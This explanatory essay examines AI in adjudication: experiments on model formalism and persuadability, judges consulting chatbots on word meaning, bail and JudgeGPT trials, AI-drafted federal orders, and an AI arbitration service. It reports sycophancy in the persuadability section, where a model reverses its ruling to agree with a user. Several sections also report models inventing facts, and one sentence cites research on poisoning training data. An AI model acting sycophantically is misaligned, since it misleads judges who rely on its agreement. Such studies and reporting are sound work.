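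Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* explains that the experiment varied whether the law was a rule or a standard, where the accident happened and how sympathetic the parties were. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time.

The judges' score is startling because, with only two possible answers, a coin toss would have been right about half the time. With 61 judges, the margin of error runs from roughly 40 to 65 per cent. Klerman and Spamann had titled their paper *Law Matters—Less than We Thought*.

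Posner and Saran kept Klerman and Spamann's definition of an error as any departure from the law. They acknowledged that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a standard may be using discretion that the standard allows, so some of the "errors" under South Dakota law may have been legitimate decisions. Departures from Wyoming's rule are much harder to defend this way, because the rule leaves judges nothing to weigh. The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

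GPT-5's perfect score covers only eight versions of one dispute, made by combining two options for each of three factors. Running them many times does not test the model on other areas of law. GPT-5's training data may also have included Klerman and Spamann's paper, which discusses the correct answers. Federal judges normally have law clerks who research technical points like this one, so the experiment tested judges without their usual help.

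### Later models and longer tasks

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, like GPT-5, made no errors in *Silicon Formalism*, though some other models did. Posner and Saran concluded that models were moving towards error-free formalism, but left open whether this made them better or worse judges than people.

Models have done far worse when they had to write a ruling. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. They scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90 per cent. In the written part, the examiners found that GPT-4.1 had "invented a problem not present in the case" and called Claude's ruling "a patchwork of mismatched fragments". Across the models, less than 40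 per cent of the legal reasoning was accurate.

These models are older than GPT-5, and they probably handle Polish contract law less well than American accident law, so the exam does not contradict the Chicago result. But a judge who drafts a ruling has to identify the issues, whereas in the choice-of-law experiment the researchers had already reduced the case to one question with two answers.

### Law or justice, depending on the instruction

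*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports the most extensive test of AI formalism. Katz and Zamir ran six experiments with short case descriptions in which the legal rule conflicted with justice in the particular case. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, and collected about 50,000 decisions.

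The human participants balanced law against justice, but the models did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in their reasons, and they disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice. So the models can depart from a rule when told to, but they seem to have trouble weighing law and justice together.

Suppose a tenant must appeal an eviction within ten days and files on the eleventh because she was in hospital. A human judge might excuse a delay of one day but not one of three months. A model told to apply the law might reject both late appeals, and one told to do justice might accept both. Whoever writes the model's instructions would then make the most important decision, before any tenant appeals.

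Katz and Zamir found that asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would decide, somewhat reduced their formalism. Posner and Saran had tried both prompts with GPT-4o, but they did not reduce its formalism. The two studies used different cases, which may explain the difference. Even with these prompts, Katz and Zamir found the models far more rigid than people. Asking the models to give reasons or showing them precedents changed their answers very little, although both affected the human participants.

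The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. Katz and Zamir regard consistency as generally good, since two tenants with the same excuse should get the same answer, but they also discuss its disadvantages. For example, when the law is unclear and trial judges disagree, a higher court can compare their reasons and choose among them, but if every trial court used the same model, they could all adopt a mistaken reading without any disagreement to reveal it.

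*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a sentencing experiment, measured accuracy by closeness to the average of the judges' sentences. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did. But this measure rewards consistency, so a program that always returned the average would have scored perfectly even if the judges as a group were far too harsh.

### Whether the better advocate wins

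Many disputes reach an appeal court because the legal rule does not settle them, and formalism then gives a judge little guidance. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested whether AI judges in such cases favour the side with the better advocate. They chose 15 appeals in which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 arguments. Twenty configurations of other or similar models then acted as the judge. In each trial, the AI judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates.

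Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random. If the quality of the arguments made no difference, each advocate would win about half its trials. They measured persuadability as the distance from that half:

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| ÷ 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are each advocate's wins, and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the result is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25, so the stronger advocate wins 25 percentage points more often than it would by chance.

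Every AI judge could be persuaded to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58 and 70 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and 91 per cent of the time. The table gives win rates for five of the set-ups, from trials in which the advocates had not seen the arguments from the real case.

| AI judge | Stronger advocate wins, average of all pairs | Stronger advocate wins, most unequal pair | Result changes when the order of the sides is reversed |
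|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 73% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 61% | 67% | 11% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 90% | 16% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% |

As the last column shows, GPT-5-nano changed its decision in more than half the trials when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. It probably looks the hardest to persuade because it couldn't tell a strong argument from a weak one. The larger models were more stable, but a litigant could still reasonably complain if the order of the briefs could change the result in one case out of nine.

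A good judge should respond to a better argument, so it is hard to tell how much of this persuasion was legitimate. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the more persuasive one in only 100, about 10 more than expected by chance. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest overall, as the AI judges did. But the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither graduate ranked it last. The AI judges apparently responded to something these two readers did not value.

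The legal content of the arguments mattered somewhat. Suttle and Lillis had two of the advocates each argue against a copy of itself, and gave only one of the copies a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, though the advantage was usually small.

The experiment included no human judges, so it cannot show whether good advocacy sways AI judges more or less than human ones. Clients pay a lot for skilled lawyers, presumably because they expect human judges to be persuadable too.

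Suttle and Lillis also tested how models respond when only one side argues. They first had each model decide a case without any arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 11 per cent of the time when it saw only the new argument, but 55 per cent of the time when the conversation also included its first answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that models pick up when developers train them to be helpful. GPT-5.1 did not show the same pattern. If a judge disputes a chatbot's first answer, the chatbot may therefore soon agree, and its agreement is weak evidence that the judge was right.

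Models do not always give the same answer to a hard question, even when they are given no arguments. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which the same models often reached different conclusions from the same facts and law. GPT-5's perfect consistency on the choice-of-law problem may depend on how clear the answer was.

### Mistakes or good judgment?

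Posner and Saran argued in their first paper that the judges' "apparent weakness" is "actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. They also argued that because GPT-4o decided like the students, it must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students make better judges than professionals do.

The comparison with students is weaker than it looks, because experienced judges are probably better than students at running a trial or noticing when a witness is evasive. They might be better judges overall even if sympathy makes some of their decisions worse. The war-crimes experiment is also an awkward example of wise flexibility, because the defendant's likeability had no bearing on whether the lower court's legal ruling was correct. If a likeable defendant has a better chance of overturning his conviction, an unlikeable one has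 a worse chance and could fairly call that prejudice.

*Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a classic New York case, is a better argument for flexibility. A young man had poisoned his grandfather to secure his inheritance. The will was valid, and the statute on wills had no exception for murderers. The court still refused to let him inherit, relying on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. A strict formalist would have given him the property and left the legislature to change the statute. But the majority counted the principle as part of the law, so it believed it was applying the law. Whether such a decision is an "error" depends on what counts as law, and researchers have to settle that question before they can score anyone's answers in an experiment.

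The judges' departures from the law in the choice-of-law study are harder to explain as good judgment. Judges using discretion wisely would have departed mostly where the law gave them discretion, and the study found no clear sign of that. Much of the 48 per cent was probably ordinary error. Posner said in a 2026 lecture that the judges sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge in Missouri who co-wrote *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, says that if the law and evidence compel her to set a bad precedent, she will "hold my nose and do it". To limit the damage, she may rule aloud instead of publishing an opinion, add a footnote saying that she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider its approach. Before ruling, she warns the lawyers that they may regret not settling. The experiments did not measure this kind of case management, because the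 participants worked from written materials and had no real lawyers to warn. Judges may be more formalist in their final rulings, and more flexible in how they handle a case, than the war-crimes experiment suggests.

Norton and Rapoport quote Jason Willick of the *Washington Post*, who wrote that the first study shows either the fallibility of human judges or "their superior wisdom", and that these may be the same thing. The experiments cannot distinguish fallibility from wisdom because nobody asked the judges to defend their departures. A judge who misread the Wyoming rule and one who thought it would be unjust in this case would count as making the same error.

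### Posner's "official story"

Posner discussed both experiments in his university's annual Ryerson Lecture on 16 April 2026. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that he described three obstacles to replacing judges with AI. A model can give plausible legal reasons that may not be the reasons for its decision. Human judges also work within a hierarchy of courts, and they respond to political and social pressures that would be hard to reproduce in software.

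He called the remaining obstacle the "paradox of the official story". Judges usually write opinions as if the legal rules had determined the outcome, even when experience or sympathy played a part. A model that learns from these opinions learns how judges justify their decisions, but not how they reach them. This could explain why GPT-4o behaved like a law student, since law students also learn largely by reading opinions.

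The explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. Katz and Zamir's models readily stopped following the rules when told to decide by justice, so the user's instructions matter as well as the training texts. Posner's point about false reasons also applies to people. The judges in the war-crimes experiment wrote about precedent when sympathy seems to have affected their decisions. A litigant can appeal a human judge's stated reasons, and could appeal a model's too.

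Posner expects judges to rely increasingly on AI, often without saying so, but does not expect it to replace them. For a case that could go either way, he said he would want a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it". This argument is about accountability, so it would apply even if the model decided such cases without any bias.

### Asking a chatbot what a word means

Some judges already use language models for the narrower task of finding out what ordinary people mean by a word. The best-known example is Judge Kevin Newsom's concurring opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), in the federal appeals court that covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Kieffaber (2025) calls it the "Deep Blue moment for law", after the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov.

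James Snell, an Alabama landscaper, had installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's garden, and a child was later hurt on it. His insurance covered landscaping, so the dispute was partly about whether installing the trampoline counted as landscaping. Newsom put the question to ChatGPT, and its answer was yes. The answer did not affect the result. The court ruled against Snell because he had told the insurer that he did no work on recreational equipment.

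Newsom argued that judges looking for ordinary meaning already consult dictionaries and have to choose among the definitions, and that a model trained on vast amounts of everyday writing might better show how people use a word. According to techyes' *Ai judges arbitration*, he acknowledged that models can invent things and miss speech that never appears online, and that litigants might try to manipulate them. He proposed using their answers as one source among several. In a later case, he asked three models a question about the phrase "physically restrained" ten times each, and found that the answers varied in wording but were similar in substance.

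In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reject the claim that a model's output is empirical evidence of a legal text's meaning and can make judging more objective. The claim is doubtful because a judge still has to choose the model and the question, as Snell's case shows. "Is installing an in-ground trampoline landscaping?" may get a different answer from "Would a homeowner expect a landscaper's insurance to cover a trampoline?", and the judge would still have to decide which question the contract raises.

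In Stanford Law School's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, Daniel Ho of Stanford says it is a mistake to treat ChatGPT or Claude as a "lookup engine for American English", because this overlooks how companies train and tune them. A company that wants helpful, agreeable answers may unintentionally change how the model uses a word. Harvard Law School's *can chatgpt replace judges* reports that a speaker on a panel with Newsom cited research by Google scientists, who found that an outsider could plant a false fact in a model's training data by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains.

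Defenders of Newsom's approach can point to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which uses data from a study by Jonathan Choi. He asked people and models questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from the average human answer by 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points, while a typical person differed from it by 21 to 23 points. The models were therefore about as representative as one member of the public. But a judge who wants to know how the public understands "landscaping" would not normally rely on one person's answer, and a survey of a few hundred people would come much closer to the average.

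A judge can also use a chatbot to support a claim about the world, which is closer to finding a fact. In 2025 the District of Columbia's highest court reversed a woman's conviction for leaving her dog in a hot car, because the prosecution had not proved that the dog suffered. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented, and Lawfare notes that he supported his position with answers from ChatGPT. He had asked it whether leaving a dog in a car in such heat was harmful, to show that the danger was common knowledge. Most people would agree that it is harmful. Unlike Newsom's question about "landscaping", which he asked to interpret a contract, Deahl's question concerned something the prosecution had to prove, and the defence had no opportunity at trial to challenge the chatbot's answer.

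## Trials in Wisconsin and Pakistan of judges who use AI

In the Chicago experiments, judges and models answered the same questions separately. Courts that adopt AI usually have a judge review its output. That review protects the parties only if the judge notices when the output is wrong and accepts it when it is right. Two randomised trials have given working judges machine help. The Wisconsin trial compared the accuracy of bail decisions made with and without a risk score, while the Pakistan trial mostly measured how much judges used a chatbot and how many cases their courts resolved.

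### Bail hearings in Dane County

At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit money with the court to get out of jail (cash bail) or can leave without paying anything in advance (a signature bond). The judge has to predict whether the person, if freed without paying, would miss a court date or commit a new crime.

A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores these risks from the person's age and criminal history, without using race or gender. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail. Kosuke Imai of Harvard and his colleagues randomly chose the hearings at which the judge would see the scores and the recommendation. The judge could disregard the recommendation, as *Loomis* requires for scores at sentencing. They first described the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted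 Human Decision-Making* (2020).

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The formula produced a recommendation for every case, so they could also see how often the judge's decision matched a recommendation the judge had not seen.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
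|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Judge imposed cash bail when the formula recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge gave a signature bond when the formula recommended it | 85% | 89% |
| Judge imposed cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |

Seeing the recommendation changed few of the judge's decisions. It moved some people from a signature bond to cash bail and others the opposite way, so the share who got cash bail hardly changed. When the judge and the formula disagreed, the formula was usually harsher.

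### Counting errors that nobody can see

Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would otherwise have missed court or committed an offence, or gave a signature bond to someone who would not have. They could see how people released on signature bonds behaved, but could not know how those given cash bail would have behaved without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it affects most attempts to compare judges with algorithms.

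Random assignment solves part of the problem. If there are 1,000 hearings in each group, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond, even though nobody knows that number. If the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of these people in one group and 620 in the other, about 20 fewer people in the second group get cash bail needlessly. The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing the error rate in either group. The trial never tested the formula acting alone, so they could only calculate a range for how it would have compared with the judge.

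The judge's error rate was the same with and without the recommendation. The formula alone tended to do worse, with a significantly higher error rate than the judge's for missed court dates and new violent crime, whether or not the judge had seen the recommendation. In particular, it recommended cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

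This is good evidence about bail in one county, but the error rate counts unnecessary cash bail the same as a missed violent crime, which few courts would do. The trial also tested predictions of future conduct. A judge deciding whether Daniel Reed robbed the shop might be better or worse at spotting a machine's mistake.

### When a reviewer reduces errors

Whether review makes a machine's output more accurate depends on three rates. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *o* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. After review, the error rate is:

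*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

Review lowers the error rate only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *o*.

If a system gets 8 out of 100 cases wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of those errors but wrongly overturns 5 per cent of the correct answers, total errors rise from 8 to 8.6. The reviewer fixes 4 errors but adds 4.6 new ones, because 5 per cent of the 92 correct answers is 4.6. The system has so many more correct answers than errors that even a small rate of mistakes in reviewing the correct ones outweighs the corrections.

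The same reviewer would help with a worse system, cutting errors from 20 per 100 cases to 14, but would do more harm with a better one, raising errors from 2 per 100 to 5.9. The same calculation applies to an arbitrator who checks a machine-drafted award.

In a yes-or-no decision, the condition is met if more than half of the outputs the reviewer overturns were wrong. In the first example, the reviewer overturns 8.6 outputs, of which only 4 were wrong. The condition is harder to meet with a draft judgment, because a judge may spot a false statement and replace it with another false one.

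In Dane County, the judge who saw the formula's recommendations rejected about a quarter of them and made fewer errors than the formula on missed court dates and violent crime. Most of those rejections must therefore have been right on these two measures. But the judge did equally well without the formula. A county could truthfully say that human review had improved on the formula, even though the formula had not improved the judge's decisions.

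Other judges seem to be much worse at this. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that about 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent did better. The researchers did not randomly assign the advice, so they had to infer the judges' accuracy from how cases reached different judges. Still, the result suggests that the same review rule could reduce errors in one courtroom and increase them in the next. A court would need to record overrides and follow up the outcomes to know which effect the rule was having.

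### Agreeing too easily

A reviewer can also fail by trusting the machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias. A reviewer who approves everything leaves the machine's error rate unchanged, and the result can be worse than if the reviewer had decided alone. In *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had volunteers classify simulated medical images with advice from a deliberately biased AI system. The volunteers copied its mistakes and kept making them after the researchers removed the advice.

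The Dane County judge showed only mild signs of this. But a judge who sets bail regularly will have her own view, and a recommendation of "cash bail" is easy to reject. A draft ruling is harder to check because it makes many separate claims. If a draft contains 50 factual statements, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right, and the mistakes are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. To find any mistake, the judge has to check the draft against the record, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save.

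Telling judges to be more sceptical may not help, because they will probably overturn more of the correct outputs along with the wrong ones. They need some way to tell correct outputs from wrong ones, such as a link from each statement to the page of testimony or earlier judgment behind it.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

JudgeGPT, the Pakistani chatbot, had links of this kind. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) developed it with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy, using OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, and report on it in *Courts of Tomorrow*. When a judge asks a question, the software searches about 129,000 judgments and statutes and gives the model the ten most relevant passages. Footnotes in the answer link to those passages. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its district courts had about 1.86 million cases pending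 in 2024.

The trial involved 1,559 judges, about half of all the trial judges in the country.

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored training | 1,197 | Yes | Six lectures on using JudgeGPT, including how to check its answers |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | A general course on technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | The same general course |

Tailored training greatly increased judges' use of the AI. After 40 weeks, judges who had received it had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts. Judges who had access but took only the general course had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50 prompts.

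Judges in the control group also used AI. In the follow-up survey, 55 per cent of those who answered said they used a generative AI system in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. In the sample of written opinions, detection software classified about 15 per cent of the control judges' text as AI-generated. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever other chatbots judges were using, and could understate both the benefits and the harms of AI.

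The way the researchers formed the groups also complicates the comparison. According to *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), a document in the trial's registry, they divided 980 judges between an early course and a later one in February 2024. They divided another 580 in a second draw. All the judges in the generic-training and control groups came from the second draw, but only 218 of the 1,197 with tailored training did. When Mehmood and colleagues used only those 218, the increase in frequent AI use shrank from about 13 percentage points to about 8, an increase that could have been due to chance.

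### More cases resolved, perhaps

The paper's main result is that courts where more judges had access to JudgeGPT resolved more cases. For a district where a fifth of the judges had access and tailored training, the estimated gain is about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 per cent of the average.

Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues based this estimate on a comparison of districts rather than of the three groups. They compared districts by the share of their judges who were among the first 487 to be trained, in spring 2024. Chance determined which registered judges were trained first, but not how many judges in each district had registered. The researchers found no significant differences between districts before the training on the characteristics they checked.

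The size of the effect is hard to believe. If a fifth of the judges raised their district's output by 6.3 per cent, and their colleagues' output did not change, each of them must have resolved about 32 per cent more cases than an average judge had. Yet they sent JudgeGPT only around five prompts a week. The paper's summary statistics also list an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48 for the "share" of trained judges in a district. A share cannot exceed 1, so either the table is wrong or the estimate rests on faulty data. Nationally, courts closed nearly 5 million cases in 2024, up from 3.3 million in 2023, so the researchers had to separate the effect of 487 judges from a much larger change, using a single year of later data. Their claim that JudgeGPT saves the courts about $38 for every dollar spent depends on the same estimate.

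The evidence on quality is reassuring but not conclusive. Litigants appealed about 19 of every 1,000 resolved cases, and that rate fell very slightly in districts with more trained judges. It would probably have risen if judges had started issuing obviously careless rulings. But people without money or a lawyer may not appeal a bad decision, and the researchers expect to wait several years to see how many decisions higher courts reverse.

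For 259 judges, Mehmood and colleagues also had a GPT model compare opinions from before and after the training. The model picked the later opinion in about 59 per cent of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and tailored training, and 42 per cent for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers rated 90 of the pairs, and their ratings matched the model's about as often as they matched each other's, just over 70 per cent of the time. The improvement is only weakly statistically significant, and one of the paper's tests did not rule out zero improvement.

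More importantly for fact-finding, the model and the lawyers had only the opinions. A clear, well-organised judgment can still get the facts wrong, for example by giving March as the month a tenant stopped paying when the receipts show May. The trial did not record how often JudgeGPT was wrong or how often judges noticed, so it provides neither of the figures needed to tell whether their review is useful.

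### What the judges asked

Judges asked JudgeGPT for information, such as an explanation of a legal term or procedure, in nearly 60 per cent of the prompts in its chat logs. In about a fifth, they had already settled the substance and wanted the model to write, edit or format the text.

In roughly another fifth, the judge asked the model to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the opinion with little guidance. One judge described a quarrel between two brothers over a business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Another asked whether a man accused of smuggling was entitled to bail.

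Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges do not appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That fairly describes most prompts, but the logs do not record what judges did with the answers to the rest. A judge who asked for an outcome may have disagreed with it and ruled the other way, or may have pasted the answer into the order.

Compared with the general course, tailored training led judges to use AI more for editing and summarising, and less for general legal questions, where models are more likely to invent an answer. The training may have made their work safer without making them better at catching errors, because a judge can check a summary against the original document.

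In a ruling on AI, a Pakistani court told judges to "trust-but-verify" and warned them about automation bias, according to Nukta. The court cited a study in which 58 per cent of GPT-4's legal answers contained invented material. At that error rate, even a fairly careless reviewer would do much more good than harm. JudgeGPT was probably wrong less often, since it worked from real judgments. If so, reviewers would have to be more careful for their checks to be worthwhile.

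### Two orders that skipped review

In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with AI. Both judges had a review process, but neither ruling had gone through it.

Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. Julien Neals, the New Jersey judge mentioned earlier whose intern used AI, ruled in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists the errors in both rulings. Wingate's order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the state law, referred to four people who did not appear in the case and made factual statements that the record did not support. Neals's opinion misquoted the defendants and attributed quotations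 to earlier decisions that did not contain them. It also said that judges had refused to dismiss some earlier lawsuits that they had dismissed.

Wingate (2025) wrote to the courts' administrators that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order from public court filings. Someone then filed an early draft by mistake, which he called "a lapse in human oversight". He had earlier called the errors "clerical", and now said he meant that they did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result. But a court's statement of the facts is more than clerical work, even if he is right about their effect.

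Neals (2025) also said that his chambers had released an early draft. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without telling anyone, although the judge's unwritten policy and the law school's rules both prohibited it. His ban on AI for research and drafting is now in writing. Wingate instead requires a second clerk to review every draft before he sees it, and staff must attach printed copies of all the cases the draft cites.

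A second clerk won't help if drafts don't reach her, nor will a ban if staff ignore it. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) says the admissions raise questions about how closely the judges examine what goes out under their names. The parties' lawyers found the errors in both cases, and Neals's opinion had been public for about three weeks by then.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that it had sent interim guidance to all federal courts on 31 July, about a week after both withdrawals. The guidance warns judges not to delegate decisions to AI, recommends that users independently verify everything it produces, and says they are accountable for the result. It recommends that they consider whether to disclose their use of AI but does not require disclosure. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned both judges,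 called for "more decisive, meaningful and permanent" policies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks such rules give false comfort. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some let officials depart from the algorithm's output, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that research gives little reason to think people can do what these policies expect of them.

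Green also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of its software by saying that a person makes the final decision. If the decision turns out badly, that person gets the blame, while the officials who bought the software and the company that sold it avoid much of it. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would be able to examine and approve the justification and evidence before the agency went ahead.

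In the Dane County trial, the judge corrected many of the formula's mistakes, which partly contradicts Green. The trial also supports Green's demand for evidence, because only the trial showed that the judge did equally well without the formula.

Defenders of human review can answer that it has purposes besides accuracy. If a judge has to sign a decision, the parties know who is responsible for it and can ask for reasons. Grassley could question Wingate and Neals and get an explanation, which he could not have got from Perplexity or ChatGPT. A losing party also needs reasons from someone with authority to decide, so that an appeal court can examine them. These arguments support keeping a judge even if review raises errors from 8 to 8.6 per 100, though they may not convince the people harmed by the extra errors.

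This kind of accountability depends on the judge having done the work. Appeals are also a weaker safeguard against errors of fact than errors of law, because appeal judges defer to a trial judge's findings of fact, even ones the judge copied. If a judge signs an AI draft that misstates what a witness said, the mistake could get the same deference as a finding she reached by listening to the witness. An opposing lawyer who reads the transcript may catch it, but many people in American civil courts have no lawyer.

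## The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

Unlike the two federal judges who withdrew AI-assisted rulings in 2025, the American Arbitration Association asks the parties whether AI can help write the decision. The association, a not-for-profit organisation that runs private arbitrations, opened a service on 3 November 2025 in which AI drafts the award (an arbitrator's binding decision) and a human arbitrator revises and signs it. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the service is limited for now to construction disputes between two parties who rely on documents alone.

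### From claim to signed award

Suppose an electrical subcontractor says a building contractor owes it $50,000 for extra wiring, and the contractor says it never approved the work. Both firms must agree to use the AI arbitrator, or the case follows the association's ordinary procedure. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* puts the filing fee at $2,500, which includes the human arbitrator's pay. The firms then exchange written arguments and evidence at intervals of ten business days.

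The software summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties check the summaries. If it describes an email approving a subcontractor's wiring as a complaint about the wiring, the subcontractor can correct the summary. The software also produces a timeline and a list of key issues for the parties to comment on. It picks a human arbitrator from the association's list, and either side can reject its choice.

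In the next stage, the arbitrator edits the software's account of the key issues and comments on its analysis of them, and the software then drafts an award. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* states that the parties see neither the analysis nor the draft. The subcontractor can therefore correct a summary of its email, but not a conclusion drawn from it. If the draft treats the contractor's silence as a refusal, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake. When the award arrives, neither firm can tell which findings came from the software.

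The association says that a human always decides the case, but Evenchik, Brauer and Martin (2025) describe the AI as "a finder of fact and law" in *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*. Special rules for the service took effect on 18 February 2026. Under these rules, the parties consent to a preliminary AI decision, which a person then reviews, according to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026).

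The right description depends on how thorough that review is, and the association had published no firm guidance on this when *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* appeared. At $400 an hour, the filing fee would pay for about six hours of an arbitrator's time. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) worries that arbitrators will tend to accept the software's output, and the Wisconsin and Pakistan trials do not show that a reviewer will catch its errors.

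### What 1,500 past awards can teach

The association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards and refined it with help from arbitrators and construction lawyers. Like past verdicts, these awards show what the arbitrators decided, not whether they were right. Gorer points out that the software may absorb the arbitrators' habits. If most of them denied payment for extra work done without written approval, the software may also reject the subcontractor's claim, even if the contractor's manager told the subcontractor's electricians on site to carry on. Outsiders cannot easily check for such patterns, because arbitration awards are usually confidential.

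The American Arbitration Association says the service makes cases 20 to 25 per cent faster and 35 to 45 per cent cheaper than its ordinary documents-only procedure. It now calls these figures "early results", but its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed very similar ones to "early testing" three weeks before the service opened, so they cannot have come from paying customers. The association also told Bloomberg Government that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40 to 50 per cent (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026).

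The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the service had issued no awards by March 2026. The association's page on the service does not list how many cases it has handled or awards it has issued. Quinn Emanuel attributes the lack of awards partly to the requirement that both sides agree to use the service. A contractor that owes money has little reason to agree to a process that could order it to pay sooner.

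Speed and cost also don't measure accuracy. The association could test accuracy by having the system draft awards for old disputes absent from its training data, then asking experienced arbitrators to compare the drafts with the original awards without knowing which was which. It could also publish how often its arbitrators change the outcome of a draft.

### The Resolution Simulator

The association has also built a version without a human arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association (2026) announced this tool, the Resolution Simulator, on 4 March for one party to use alone. The party uploads the arguments and evidence for both sides, checks the software's summaries and receives a non-binding simulated decision. The law firm Dechert expected the tool in June, but the American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* gives August as the launch date and extends the tool to documents-only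 commercial disputes.

A forecast like this could help the two firms settle. Suppose that an arbitrator would award the subcontractor either the full $50,000 or nothing, and that arbitration would cost each firm $5,000. If the subcontractor thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it expects $40,000 less its costs, so it will not settle for less than $35,000. If the contractor puts the subcontractor's chance at 40 per cent, it expects to lose $20,000 plus its costs, so it will not pay more than $25,000. In general, a settlement is possible only if

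(*p* − *q*) × *J* ≤ *c*₁ + *c*₂

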